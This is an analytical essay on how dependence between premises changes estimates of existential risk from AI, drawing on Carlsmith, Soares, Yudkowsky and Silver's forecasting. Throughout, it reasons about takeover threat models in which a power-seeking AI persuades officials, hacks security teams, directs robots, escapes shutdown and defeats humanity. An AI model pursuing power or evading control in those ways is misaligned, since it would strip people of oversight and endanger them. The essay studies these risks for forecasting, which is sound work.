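*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a risk model conjunctive if disaster requires all of several conditions and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. Its examples are Carlsmith's six-step argument, which is conjunctive, and a disjunctive model from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that has long warned about advanced AI.

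Suppose persuasion, hacking and robotics were three routes to catastrophe, each sufficient on its own. If they were independent, the probability that at least one is open would be 1 − 0.69³ = 0.67. In the two-level example, the probability that all three are closed is 0.3 × 0.2³ + 0.7 × 0.9³ = 0.51, so the probability that at least one is open is 0.49.

The shared capability level raises the joint probability and lowers the probability of at least one for the same reason. It doesn't change how many premises are true on average, which is 3 × 0.31 = 0.93 either way. It makes them more likely to be all true or all false:

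| Premises true | If independent | In the two-level example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.329 | 0.513 |
| Exactly one | 0.443 | 0.199 |
| Exactly two | 0.199 | 0.134 |
| All three | 0.030 | 0.154 |

For two premises, the probability that at least one is true equals the sum of their individual probabilities minus the probability that both are true. Dependence that raises the probability of both therefore lowers the probability of at least one by the same amount.

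Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, proved the general result for any number of associated events. Premises that share a capability level and have rising response curves meet this condition. The probability that all the events happen is at least the product of their separate probabilities. The probability that none happens is at least the product of their separate probabilities of not happening, so the probability that at least one happens is no higher than it would be if the events were independent.

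Engineers apply both halves to machines, as Huseby and Dahl show in *STK3405*, a reliability course at the University of Oslo. A series system works only while every component works, and a parallel system works while any component does. When the components' lifetimes are associated, assuming independence underestimates the reliability of a series system and overestimates that of a parallel system. A maximal-capability conjunction is like a series system, and a list of alternative routes is like a parallel one.

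The Fréchet bounds have a counterpart for alternative routes. The probability that at least one route is open can't be lower than the largest marginal or higher than the sum of the marginals. Suppose three routes have marginals of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each opens when a shared capability level reaches a known threshold. The probability that at least one is open is then 0.5, the largest marginal, because the harder routes are open only when the easiest is. If the routes were independent, it would be 0.72. Adding the marginals gives 1, which would be right only if no two routes could be open together.

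In the model with uncertain thresholds, ten routes with even odds are all closed only if θ is the lowest of eleven draws, which has probability 1/11. If the routes were independent, the probability would be 1/1024. With a long list of routes, the chance that at least one is open therefore depends mainly on how likely the lowest capability levels are. If AI might turn out too weak for any of the routes, adding more of the same kind does little to raise the risk.

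### Using the shared cause consistently

A defender who says that persuasion, hacking and robotics depend on the same capability level can't then treat them as three independent chances for AI to succeed. Someone who uses 0.154 for the argument that needs all three must use 0.49, not 0.67, for the argument that needs only one. A critic who assumes independence and multiplies the three probabilities of 0.31 gets a joint probability of 0.03, but must also accept a probability of 0.67 that at least one route is open.

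*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues both that one general ability opened up all the sciences and that the case for AI quickly outperforming humans at science has "a disjunctive character", because any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. A list of advantages strengthens the case more when they have separate causes. If one kind of general reasoning produces skill in both mathematics and physics, an AI that lacks one skill will often lack the other, so the second adds little. Speed adds more because it depends largely on computer hardware, and even a mediocre reasoner could be fast.

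As dependence grows, it also matters less whether a risk model is conjunctive or disjunctive. If three independent premises each have probability 0.31, a conjunctive model gives 0.03 and a disjunctive one gives 0.67. In the two-level example, they give 0.154 and 0.49. If all three premises had a hard threshold at the same level, both would give 0.31. Discussants quoted in *A model based approach to AI existential risk* recommended balancing pessimistic models, in which survival needs many things to go right, against optimistic ones, in which any of several things would be enough. If those things share a cause, the two kinds of model differ less than they seem to.

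According to *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, Soares makes the pessimistic argument that doom is disjunctive because success in making AI safe is conjunctive. Many things need to go right, and the failure of any one could be fatal. The claims about doom and success are equivalent. The conditions for success could also share a cause, such as how competently companies and governments handle new technology. If they do, the probability of survival is at least the probability that institutions are competent enough to meet all the conditions, however many are listed.

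*AI doom is not only disjunctive* disputes some of Soares's conditions. It gives one of them more than a 95 percent chance of being met if the others are, and considers another already more or less met. It also warns against judging an argument by its form, since ten conditions that each have probability 0.99 are likely to all be met.

Its own estimate combines both forms. For the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), it gives a probability of 0.35 that the AI has goals that could lead it to seek power, 0.25 that developers fail to align it, 0.75 that it gets access to the outside world, and 0.8 that it is then powerful enough to cause catastrophe. The product is about 5 percent. Multiplying is correct here because each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps.

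The essay puts the risk across all future projects at about 25 percent, since any of them could fail. Five or six independent projects with the same 5 percent risk would produce that figure. The essay predicts many more projects than that, but it also predicts that the risk of each will fall and that their outcomes will be "highly correlated". If the correlation were perfect, so that either every project failed or none did, the total would stay at 5 percent however many projects there were. The 25 percent estimate therefore requires a substantial chance that a later project fails after the first succeeds.

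Dependence also affects the probability that a catastrophe leads to at least one of several outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count three outcomes as existential: extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Multiplying the probabilities of avoiding each one after a catastrophe, they note, gives the probability of avoiding all three only if the outcomes are conditionally independent. They don't assume this, because the outcomes can overlap and share causes. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 0.8 chance of avoiding each. The chance of suffering at least one would be 0.49 if the outcomes were independent, but 0.2 if the same surviving institutions would prevent either all three or none.

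### Arguments that combine required steps and alternative routes

Many arguments combine conjunctive and disjunctive parts. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the example of a disaster that occurs if two conditions are both true or if a third is true. Suppose an AI could take over either by combining persuasion and hacking or by using robotics alone. If the three premises are independent and each has probability 0.31, the probability that at least one route works is 0.376. In the two-level example, it is 0.355. The shared capability level raises the probability that the first route works, but it raises the probability that both routes work by slightly more.

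*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) arranges the steps differently. Transformative AI must arrive, with probability p₁, and then take over, with probability p₂. After that, there are two routes to doom, and humanity avoids both only if the AI is well aligned and corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The formula allows for dependence if the probabilities are conditional, so that p₄, for example, is the probability of the second route given that the first has not led to doom. Using marginal probabilities instead could give a badly wrong result. If all four steps behaved like the premises in the two-level example, entering 0.31 for each would give 0.05, but the true probability would be 0.19. Dependence raises the probability much more here than in the previous case because every path to doom needs both of the first two steps and at least one more.

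## What learning one premise says about the others

The chain rule gives the joint probability of three premises exactly:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Dependence between the premises changes only the second and third factors. In the two-level example, the chain is

0.31 × 0.642 × 0.775 = 0.154

which is the joint probability that averaging over the capability levels gave. The critic is right about the first factor, but uses 0.31 again for the other two. Someone who has learned that the persuasion premise is true should give hacking a probability of 0.64, and someone who has learned that both are true should give robotics 0.78.

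### Updating up and down

Learning whether the persuasion premise is true changes the probability of the hacking premise because it is evidence about capability. The persuasion premise is eight times as likely to be true if capability is high as if it is low (0.8 against 0.1). Learning that it is true therefore multiplies the odds of high capability by eight, from 3:7 to 24:7, which is a probability of 0.77. The probability of the hacking premise is then 0.77 × 0.8 + 0.23 × 0.1 = 0.64. Learning that a second premise is true multiplies the odds of high capability by eight again, to 192:7, which is a probability of 0.96.

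A false premise is evidence of low capability. The probability that a premise is false is 0.2 if capability is high and 0.9 if capability is low, so learning that one is false divides the odds of high capability by 4.5.

| What someone has learned | Probability of high capability | Probability of the next premise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| One premise is true | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Two are true | 0.96 | 0.78 |
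| One is false | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Two are false | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| One is true and one is false | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The current probability of the hacking premise must equal the average of its possible updated values, weighted by how likely each update is. The persuasion premise has a 0.31 probability of being true, which would raise the probability of the hacking premise to 0.64, and a 0.69 probability of being false, which would lower it to 0.16. The weighted average is 0.31, the same as the hacking premise's original probability. A defender who says that success at persuasion would make hacking more likely must therefore accept that failure at persuasion would make it less likely.

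The order of the premises doesn't affect the product, but it can change the factors considerably. In the earlier example with known hard thresholds, hacking had a marginal probability of 0.5, persuasion 0.3 and robotics 0.2. Multiplying from the easiest premise to the hardest gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.2, while multiplying from the hardest to the easiest gives 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2. Learning that the hacking premise is true would raise the probability of the robotics premise only from 0.2 to 0.4.

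### When a success says little about the others

These updates depend on uncertainty about capability, so arguments that fix the capability level at the outset gain nothing from them.

A success is also weaker evidence about the other premises if something other than general capability could explain it. Suppose a developer has trained its system on millions of recorded sales calls and negotiations, so that the persuasion premise has probability 0.4 even if capability is low. The premise is then only twice as likely to be true at the high level as at the low one. Learning that it is true raises the probability of high capability to 0.46 instead of 0.77, and the probability of the hacking premise to 0.42 instead of 0.64. If the training made the persuasion premise equally likely at both levels, the probability of the hacking premise would stay at 0.31.

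An unusually weak target has a similar effect. Suppose an AI breaks into a town council's network that still uses the manufacturer's default password. This would not satisfy the hacking premise, which requires success against the best security teams of 2026, but people might still take it as a sign of what the AI could do. If a high-capability system would succeed with probability 0.99 and a low-capability one with probability 0.95, the break-in raises the probability of the persuasion premise only from 0.31 to 0.32. A failure would be much more informative, lowering that probability to 0.16, as much as if the hacking premise had proved false.

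### Nate Silver's six stages

Even people who know the chain rule may underestimate the later factors. In the best-known example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to the reference entry *multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each, and multiplying six 50 percent chances gives about 1.6 percent.

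By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put the chance at about 75 percent.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy: listing the stages leading to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. He thought Silver had probably pictured the later stages as they looked in August, instead of imagining what he would believe about Trump after four victories. Yudkowsky argued that even people who try to imagine the victories change their beliefs less than they would if they saw them happen.

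He described two further mistakes. People overlook other routes to the same outcome, though he didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case. They also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. For the markets to reach about 75 percent, Trump's chances at the last two stages had to be something like 0.9 and 0.8. Yudkowsky said these would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them.

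The model with uncertain thresholds shows how a shared cause could produce such figures. Here Trump's strength as a candidate replaces the capability level, and each stage has its own uncertain difficulty. If he has a 50 percent chance of passing each stage considered alone, he passes all six with probability 1/7, or 14 percent. He passes the first four with probability 1/5, so after that his chance of passing the last two is 5/7, or 71 percent. The closeness to the market's figure is partly luck, because the model uses no election data.

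In this model, the factor for a tenth stage would be 10/11. Someone who capped every factor at 3/4 would get a probability of 0.033 for all ten stages instead of 0.091.

Silver revised his estimate slowly as the race went on. Morris (2016) reports that in early January 2016 Silver still gave Trump only a 12 or 13 percent chance. Silver later said he should have started at 10 to 12 percent, a claim Wang (2016) discusses in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. An average probability of about 0.69 per stage, instead of 0.5, would have produced an estimate in that range.

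The case is weaker evidence about forecasting in general. Events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky picked this forecast after it had gone wrong. Traders in March also knew more than that Trump had passed four stages, such as which rivals were left.

### Imagined evidence and observed evidence

*Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) tested whether people update less on evidence they only imagine. A computer chose one of two bags with equal probability and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many blue and orange balls each bag held, and judged how likely the ball was to have come from each bag. One group saw the ball's colour before judging. A second group said what they would believe if the ball were, for example, blue.

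The correct answer is the same in both cases, but the group that imagined the colour made errors more than 50 percent larger on average. Its members tended to stay too close to even odds, and the effect was greater when the colour was strong evidence. Most of the academic economists the researchers surveyed had expected that considering the possible colours in advance would make no difference or reduce errors.

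A third group gave answers for both colours before seeing the ball. This removed the extra error when blue was as strong evidence for one bag as orange was for the other, but it didn't help when one colour was stronger evidence. In the two-level example, a true premise is stronger evidence than a false one, since it multiplies the odds of high capability by 8 while a false one divides them by 4.5. So considering both possibilities might not be enough to correct a forecaster's later factors.

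Suppose a forecaster raises each later factor only halfway from 0.31 to its correct value. The product is then 0.31 × 0.476 × 0.543 = 0.08, which is about half the correct figure but well above the critic's 0.03.

The experiment supports Yudkowsky's claim about imagined evidence in a simple setting where participants knew exactly how informative each colour was. Nobody knows how much an AI's success at persuasion would reveal about its ability to hack. A forecaster could also overestimate the connection and set the later factors too high.

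### Defences of estimating in stages

The chain rule itself is valid. Defenders of estimating in stages disagree with Yudkowsky about how often people get the conditional probabilities badly wrong and whether any alternative is better.

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For example, he thought the cost of simulating his brain was unlikely to be an obstacle, because a world that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. He agreed that conditioning fully is very hard, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested a connection Kaufman might have missed.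 If a frozen body stayed safe for long enough, one explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make most of the later failures less likely.

Kaufman asked for more than two examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. He pointed out that businesses use it all the time to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product, and that it works much better than guessing the total. But a business can measure what share of the people who reach each step go on to the next, so its figures are already conditional, whereas nobody can measure how many of the AI systems that satisfy the persuasion and hacking premises also satisfy the robotics one.

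Carlsmith defends using stages on the grounds that a single overall guess, or an argument with very few premises, can hide how many things must be true together. He adds in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that biases in one method don't show that another is better. His six conditional probabilities were 0.65, 0.8, 0.4, 0.65, 0.4 and 0.95, which give about a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. A shorter version with three premises, at 0.65, 0.35 and 0.2, also gives about 5 percent. The agreement is weak evidence that the number of stages didn't affect his answer, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

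In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate came largely from the method. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain at every step will give each a probability of around a half, which yields about 1.5 percent with six steps or 12.5 percent with three. Carlsmith's figure lies between the two. Soares's own probabilities gave 77 percent when he used three premises, but only 69 percent when he quickly estimated all six. He took the gap as a sign that he too hadn't fully corrected for this effect. He argued that if the first stages come true, some underlying force is probably driving all of them, so the later stages should be given much higher probabilities.

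Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many separate things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, multiplying the probabilities is the right response. Where an underlying factor connects the premises, he recommended making it a premise too. In Silver's case, that would mean asking how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner, while allowing that he might win even if he wasn't.

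In the two-level example, the first factor would then be the 0.3 probability of high capability, followed by a factor of 0.8 for each premise. Each 0.8 stays the same whether or not the earlier premises are true, so a forecaster no longer has to imagine being surprised. The hard part is then judging how likely high capability is and what would follow from it.

A more recent, disputed estimate comes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent. He multiplied the probabilities that people build superintelligent agents (0.9), that ordinary training fails to align them (0.3), that better methods fail too (0.3), that nobody shuts them down after a near miss (0.4), and that they are able to defeat humanity (0.8). He knew of Yudkowsky's criticism and replied that each figure was conditional on the earlier ones. He thought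 his case differed from Silver's because someone who had watched Trump pass three stages would expect him to pass the rest, whereas humanity would still have several good chances to avoid disaster if AI were misaligned.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that telling yourself you are conditioning on the earlier stages doesn't mean you have done it well. He also showed that the same mistake can exaggerate a risk. Someone who splits the next century into years, and gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each, will conclude that humanity has a 63 percent chance of dying out.

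The disagreement matters most for the middle stages. If ordinary training fails because alignment is a deep problem, better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising the third factor from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the estimate to 5.2 percent. But the shared cause here is the difficulty of alignment, not necessarily a high capability level.

### The correlations among Carlsmith's reviewers

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked, asked academics, AI researchers and others to review a draft of his report. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects their comments and their probabilities for his six premises. Their overall estimates of catastrophe by 2070 ranged from about one in five million to more than 77 percent.

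In 2023, a user of the forum LessWrong calculated the correlation between the reviewers' answers for each pair of the six premises. Thirteen of the fifteen correlations were positive. If the correlations were independent and each equally likely to be positive or negative, thirteen or more would be positive only about 0.4 percent of the time.

The user warned that this result deserves almost no trust. The fifteen correlations are not independent, because they all come from the same six sets of answers by about a dozen people. Soares also gave combined figures for several stages, and the calculation split these evenly between the stages. This turned two high answers into five, which made his answers look more consistent across stages than his own figures showed.

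### Linked premises, linked errors and linked opinions

Even a strong correlation between the reviewers' answers would not show that the premises depend on each other. Suppose one reviewer assigns persuasion, hacking and robotics a probability of 0.8 each, another assigns them 0.1 each, and both believe the three are independent. Their answers are perfectly correlated, but neither reviewer would change their probability for hacking after learning that persuasion was easy.

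The shared-capability claim is about what AI systems can do, and it would be true or false even if nobody had made a forecast.

A person's errors about unrelated events can also be linked. A forecaster who distrusts all new technology may underestimate the chances of both fusion power and laboratory-grown meat. If fusion succeeds, she has reason to raise her estimate for the meat, because she has learned that she may be too sceptical of new technology. Similarly, a sceptic who turns out to be wrong about AI persuasion might have reason to doubt his estimate for robotics, even if the two abilities had nothing in common.

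Carlsmith drew a similar distinction in his replies to Soares. He saw little connection in the world between how hard alignment is and how soon advanced AI arrives. The best link he could find was that Yudkowsky might be right about things in general, in which case several of the pessimistic premises would be true together.

Disagreement between experts does make the premises dependent for a reader who is unsure whom to believe. If the reader gives the first of the two imaginary reviewers a 0.3 chance of being right and the second 0.7, each premise has probability 0.31, and the probability that all three are true is 0.154, as in the two-level example. Averaging the reviewers' answers to each premise and then multiplying would give only 0.03, which repeats the critic's error. Learning that persuasion is easy should raise the reader's probability for the hacking premise, because it makes the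 first reviewer more likely to be right, but it is not evidence that a single capability produces both skills.

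## Arguments that assume very high capability from the start

Many arguments for catastrophe assume a superintelligent AI from the start and then describe what it could do. In the two-level example, this means assuming high capability. The three premises are then independent, and the probability that all three are true is 0.8³ = 0.512. Multiplying by the 0.3 probability of high capability gives 0.154, the same overall figure as before.

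### Counting capability twice

If an argument assumes from the start that the AI is very capable, the AI's success at persuasion gives no further evidence of its capability. The probabilities for hacking and robotics should therefore both stay at 0.8, which keeps the product at 0.51. A defender might think this is too low because the premises are correlated: an AI that can talk officials into anything must be very capable, so we should raise the probability of hacking to 0.9 and then robotics to 0.95. That would raise the product to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.68, but it would count the AI's assumed capability twice.

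The same reasoning is right for someone who assumes nothing about capability and starts with 0.31 for each premise. A probability of 0.8 already includes the full effect of high capability.

Critics can make the opposite mistake. Suppose a critic accepts a 0.3 probability of superintelligence and then gives each of the three premises 0.31. The product is 0.3 × 0.31³ = 0.009, which is seventeen times too low. Each 0.31 averages in cases where AI turns out weak, so the critic counts that possibility four times, once in the 0.3 and once in each premise. A critic who doubts the robotics premise because AI progress might stall is making this mistake, since the first step of the argument already includes the chance of a stall.

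Few arguments specify an exact capability level. Carlsmith's first premise sets only a minimum, and he warns in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that "better than human" is very different from "arbitrarily capable", with many levels in between. If a system that met his minimum won over a ministry's staff, that would be evidence that it was well above the minimum. A defender can therefore raise the probabilities of the later premises a little, but only because capability remains uncertain within the assumed range.

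People sometimes disagree only about what would happen once AI is capable. Carlsmith's last five probabilities imply about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if advanced systems exist by 2070. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* put the chance at about 50 percent if such systems existed by 2035, because AI would then probably be improving fast and people would have had little time to work on alignment. On that view, even a 10 percent chance of such early arrival would account for Carlsmith's whole 5 percent estimate, leaving no risk from systems that arrive between 2035 and 2070. The commenter thought early arrival had a 60 percent chance, which implies a risk of at least 30 percent. Pointing out that persuasion and hacking both depend on capability would not narrow this disagreement, because both estimates already assume capable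 AI.

### Task difficulty and ceilings

Someone could know exactly how capable an AI is without knowing how hard its tasks are. A participant in another LessWrong discussion, *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, suggests that tasks vary in difficulty and that the chance of success at each rises with intelligence along an S-shaped logistic curve. Intelligence here is the logarithm of effective computing power, so each tenfold increase in that power multiplies the odds of success by the same factor.

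Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies an AI's odds of success at a task by four. A hundredfold increase would then raise a success rate of 50 percent to 94 percent, but a success rate of one in a thousand to only 1.6 percent. A large gain in intelligence can therefore make an AI very likely to succeed at one task while it still almost always fails at another.

The success rate on a task is different from the probability of a premise. Giving the persuasion premise a probability of 0.8 means being 80 percent sure that the AI could win over most officials, not that it would win over 80 percent of them. An AI that fails to break into a network can try again, but more attempts will not make a false hacking premise true.

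A premise's response curve may have a ceiling below 1, unlike a logistic curve, which approaches 1 as capability rises. If the ceilings for persuasion, hacking and robotics were 0.95, 0.95 and 0.3, and the premises were otherwise independent, their joint probability could never exceed about 0.27, however capable the AI became.

Heninger and Johnson, in *The Power of Intelligence*, argue that some abilities do have low ceilings because parts of the world are chaotic, which means that small errors grow exponentially. Weather forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only ten days, and ones a million times as precise by twenty. They report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can also behave chaotically, although nobody knows how far this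 affects the brain as a whole. If some human behaviour is unpredictable for this reason, even a superintelligence might find people hard to control precisely over long periods.

Commenters replied that an AI could control things without predicting them. People cope with weather they can't forecast, and a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it. One commenter thought chaos even makes a system easier to steer, because a tiny push can have large effects. Another answered that steering requires constant contact, and that anyone who reacts faster can cancel the pushes. For the persuasion premise, the argument that control doesn't require prediction is more convincing, because an AI on a video call can watch an official's reactions and adjust what it says. Chaos would be a bigger obstacle to a plan that depended on what thousands of people did months later.

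*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more broadly that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems, such as proving theorems, coding and playing chess, but brings diminishing returns in the real world. If so, AI may be able to improve further at hacking than at persuasion or robotics, since much of hacking is working with code. Most of the AI achievements listed in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) fit this pattern, including mathematical proofs, faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Even with diminishing returns, though, small gains can add up to a large one if capability rises far enough.

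Greater intelligence might also do little to speed up capability gains. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) simulated agents at five levels of intelligence and measured how long each took to make every capability gain available to it. The most intelligent agent was only 1.02 to 1.12 times as fast as the next, which the paper already counts as superintelligent. In a digital setting, the superintelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when the simulation included chokepoints. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and a limit on the advantage is built into its equations. Still, speed matters to premises with a deadline. If an AI needs until 2040 to learn how to direct robots in skilled work, the robotics premise is false for 2035.

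### Denain and Ho's proposal for studying difficulty

Denain and Ho, in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), argue that people have thought hard about how good AIs might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are. They cite as an example Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a vast population of superhuman AIs will probably develop things like molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of starting to invent technology. Her prediction requires AIs to improve very quickly, which Denain and Ho find plausible. It also requires that enough very good AIs could develop these technologies within a couple of years, which depends on how hard the technologies are.

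They propose that some researchers work on this in three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. Their example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward.
2. State some assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long these workers would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

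The second step fixes the capability level, and the third estimates what would be possible at that level. This estimate is separate from how likely AI is to reach the level, so researchers who follow these steps are less likely to count capability twice.

One of the three objections Denain and Ho answer is that people have already done this work. Economists have estimated how much advanced AI would increase economic output, but a world economy a hundred times larger might or might not have bioweapons capable of killing everyone. The closest existing work is exploratory engineering, in which researchers design a future technology in detail. For example, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg used a published probe design to argue that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. Such studies rarely cover what difference AI would make. Denain and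 Ho know of only one public exception, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build and that could double in size within weeks.

Others object that the future is too uncertain. Denain and Ho reply that exploratory engineering has worked before. In 1903, 41 years before any rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels, but not gunpowder, could propel a rocket fast enough for space travel. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites could relay radio and telephone signals around the world about 19 years before this happened. Denain and Ho admit that they chose successful examples. Without a count of the designs that failed, the method's reliability is unknown.

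The remaining objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Denain and Ho suggest modelling something weaker, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. If those AIs could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could. If they couldn't, people would at least know they were arguing about what the extra intelligence would add.

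This answer assumes that response curves never fall as capability rises, which is reasonable when nobody is improving the defences. It is more useful to people defending these arguments than to their critics. If a billion experts would succeed, so would anything smarter, but their failure wouldn't show that something smarter would also fail, unless the obstacle is one that thinking can't remove, such as the time it takes to build a factory.

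The method would suit premises about physical tasks better than premises about influencing people. An engineer could estimate what a robot needs to repair a power station, much as Tsiolkovsky had an equation for the motion of a rocket, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate what it would take to get an official to hand over a password.

### The return to intelligence as a second shared cause

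The figure of 0.51 assumes that the three premises are independent once the capability level is known. This would fail if there were a general fact about how much power intelligence brings, because that fact would still affect all three. For example, the world might be full of weaknesses in people, software and machines that a clever enough agent could exploit, or full of obstacles that no amount of cleverness can get around.

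*Nontrivial pillars of IABIED*, a LessWrong post about the thinking behind Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes two beliefs of this kind. The first, "Reality is Full of Side-channels", is that a smart enough adversary will find a way to do what you thought was impossible, so people can't rely on controlling access to a system. The second, "The Gods are Weak", is that big enough computers will soon beat natural selection at almost everything. The post's author accepts both, but thinks that if this picture of AI risk is wrong, the mistake is probably in one of the beliefs the post lists.

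Suppose that capability is high and that the world is equally likely to be easy to exploit or resistant. Each premise is certain to be true in the first case and has a probability of 0.6 in the second:

| World | Probability | Each premise | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to exploit | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Resistant | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.216 |
| Weighted average | | 0.8 | 0.608 |

The probability of all three is now 0.61 instead of 0.51. The earlier split of high capability into two levels gave the same numbers, but here the uncertainty is about the world rather than the AI.

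Here a defender who assumes high capability is right to raise the later probabilities. If persuasion is easy, the world is more likely to be easy to exploit, so the probability of the hacking premise rises from 0.8 to 0.85. If hacking is easy too, the probability of the robotics premise rises to 0.89. The product is 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.89 = 0.61. The defender who got 0.68 treated success at persuasion as further evidence about the AI, but here it is evidence about the world. Failure would lower the probability of the hacking premise further than success raises it, to 0.6, because the world would have to be resistant if a highly capable AI couldn't persuade people.

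The three premises might not all share this cause. Hidden weaknesses matter most for hacking and persuasion. *Nontrivial pillars of IABIED* expresses the least confidence about physical things that are flexible, robust, and able to grow instead of decaying, because evolution still makes these far better than engineers do. If persuasion and hacking depended on the same fact about the world but robotics did not, the probability of all three would be 0.68 × 0.8 = 0.54.

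The evidence on how much power intelligence brings comes mainly from comparing species and is hard to interpret. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. In *Superintelligence 8*, one participant argued that the huge growth in human abilities over the last 20,000 years came from accumulated knowledge and could not be explained by changes in human intelligence. Another replied that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Even the first participant thought that a superintelligent AI could become extremely powerful once it had acquired human knowledge and skills. AI systems learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they start with much of the knowledge that people took thousands of years to accumulate.

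Yudkowsky and Soares grant that gains in intelligence may not always translate directly into power, and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus (*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for their book, If Anyone Builds It). They deny that this gives any reason to expect AI to stop near the human level. That is a fair reply to someone who expects AI to be no better than people. But an AI could be well above the human level at persuasion and still be unable to get most officials to break the rules within a month.

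### Making the premises true by definition

A defender of the argument could avoid all this by defining superintelligence as able to persuade, hack and direct robots. The joint probability of the three premises, given superintelligence, is then 1, and it would still be 1 if the argument needed twenty such abilities.

But the definition doesn't make AI more likely to have these abilities, so the probability of superintelligence in the two-level example falls to 0.154. Someone who kept the old figure of 0.3 and multiplied it by 1 would get 0.3, nearly twice the correct answer. This is an easy mistake because the evidence for superintelligence usually concerns something less demanding. For example, AI systems that outperform experts on difficult tests are a reason to expect AI that is better than people at many kinds of thinking, but a weaker reason to expect AI that meets a definition requiring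 it to overcome trained officials, government security teams and broken power stations.

A definition can also include the constraint premises. If superintelligence means AI that is able to defeat all human opposition, then weak defences and the absence of physical obstacles are part of what makes an AI superintelligent. The probability of superintelligence then falls to 0.039, the earlier figure for all five premises together. Carlsmith notes that an AI's success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on its own ability, and cites the engineer Eric Drexler's distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers". Bostrom defines his superpowers by comparison with the rest of civilisation, so they are superpowers in Drexler's sense too.

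Defining superintelligence only by thinking ability doesn't guarantee the three premises. Genewein and colleagues describe artificial superintelligence as a system that is more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organisations of people. They exclude progress in general robotics from their discussion, and they say that such a system would not be omnipotent and might not cure ageing or build nanobots. Heninger and Johnson use a much stronger definition, in which only the laws of physics limit thinking power and memory, and still find things that a superintelligence could not predict.

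Defining an AI by its abilities also doesn't settle what it would want. A commenter on *Nontrivial pillars of IABIED* laid out the argument for extinction as a chain of claims and thought the weakest were about the AI's motives, rather than the nature of intelligence or the means of destruction.

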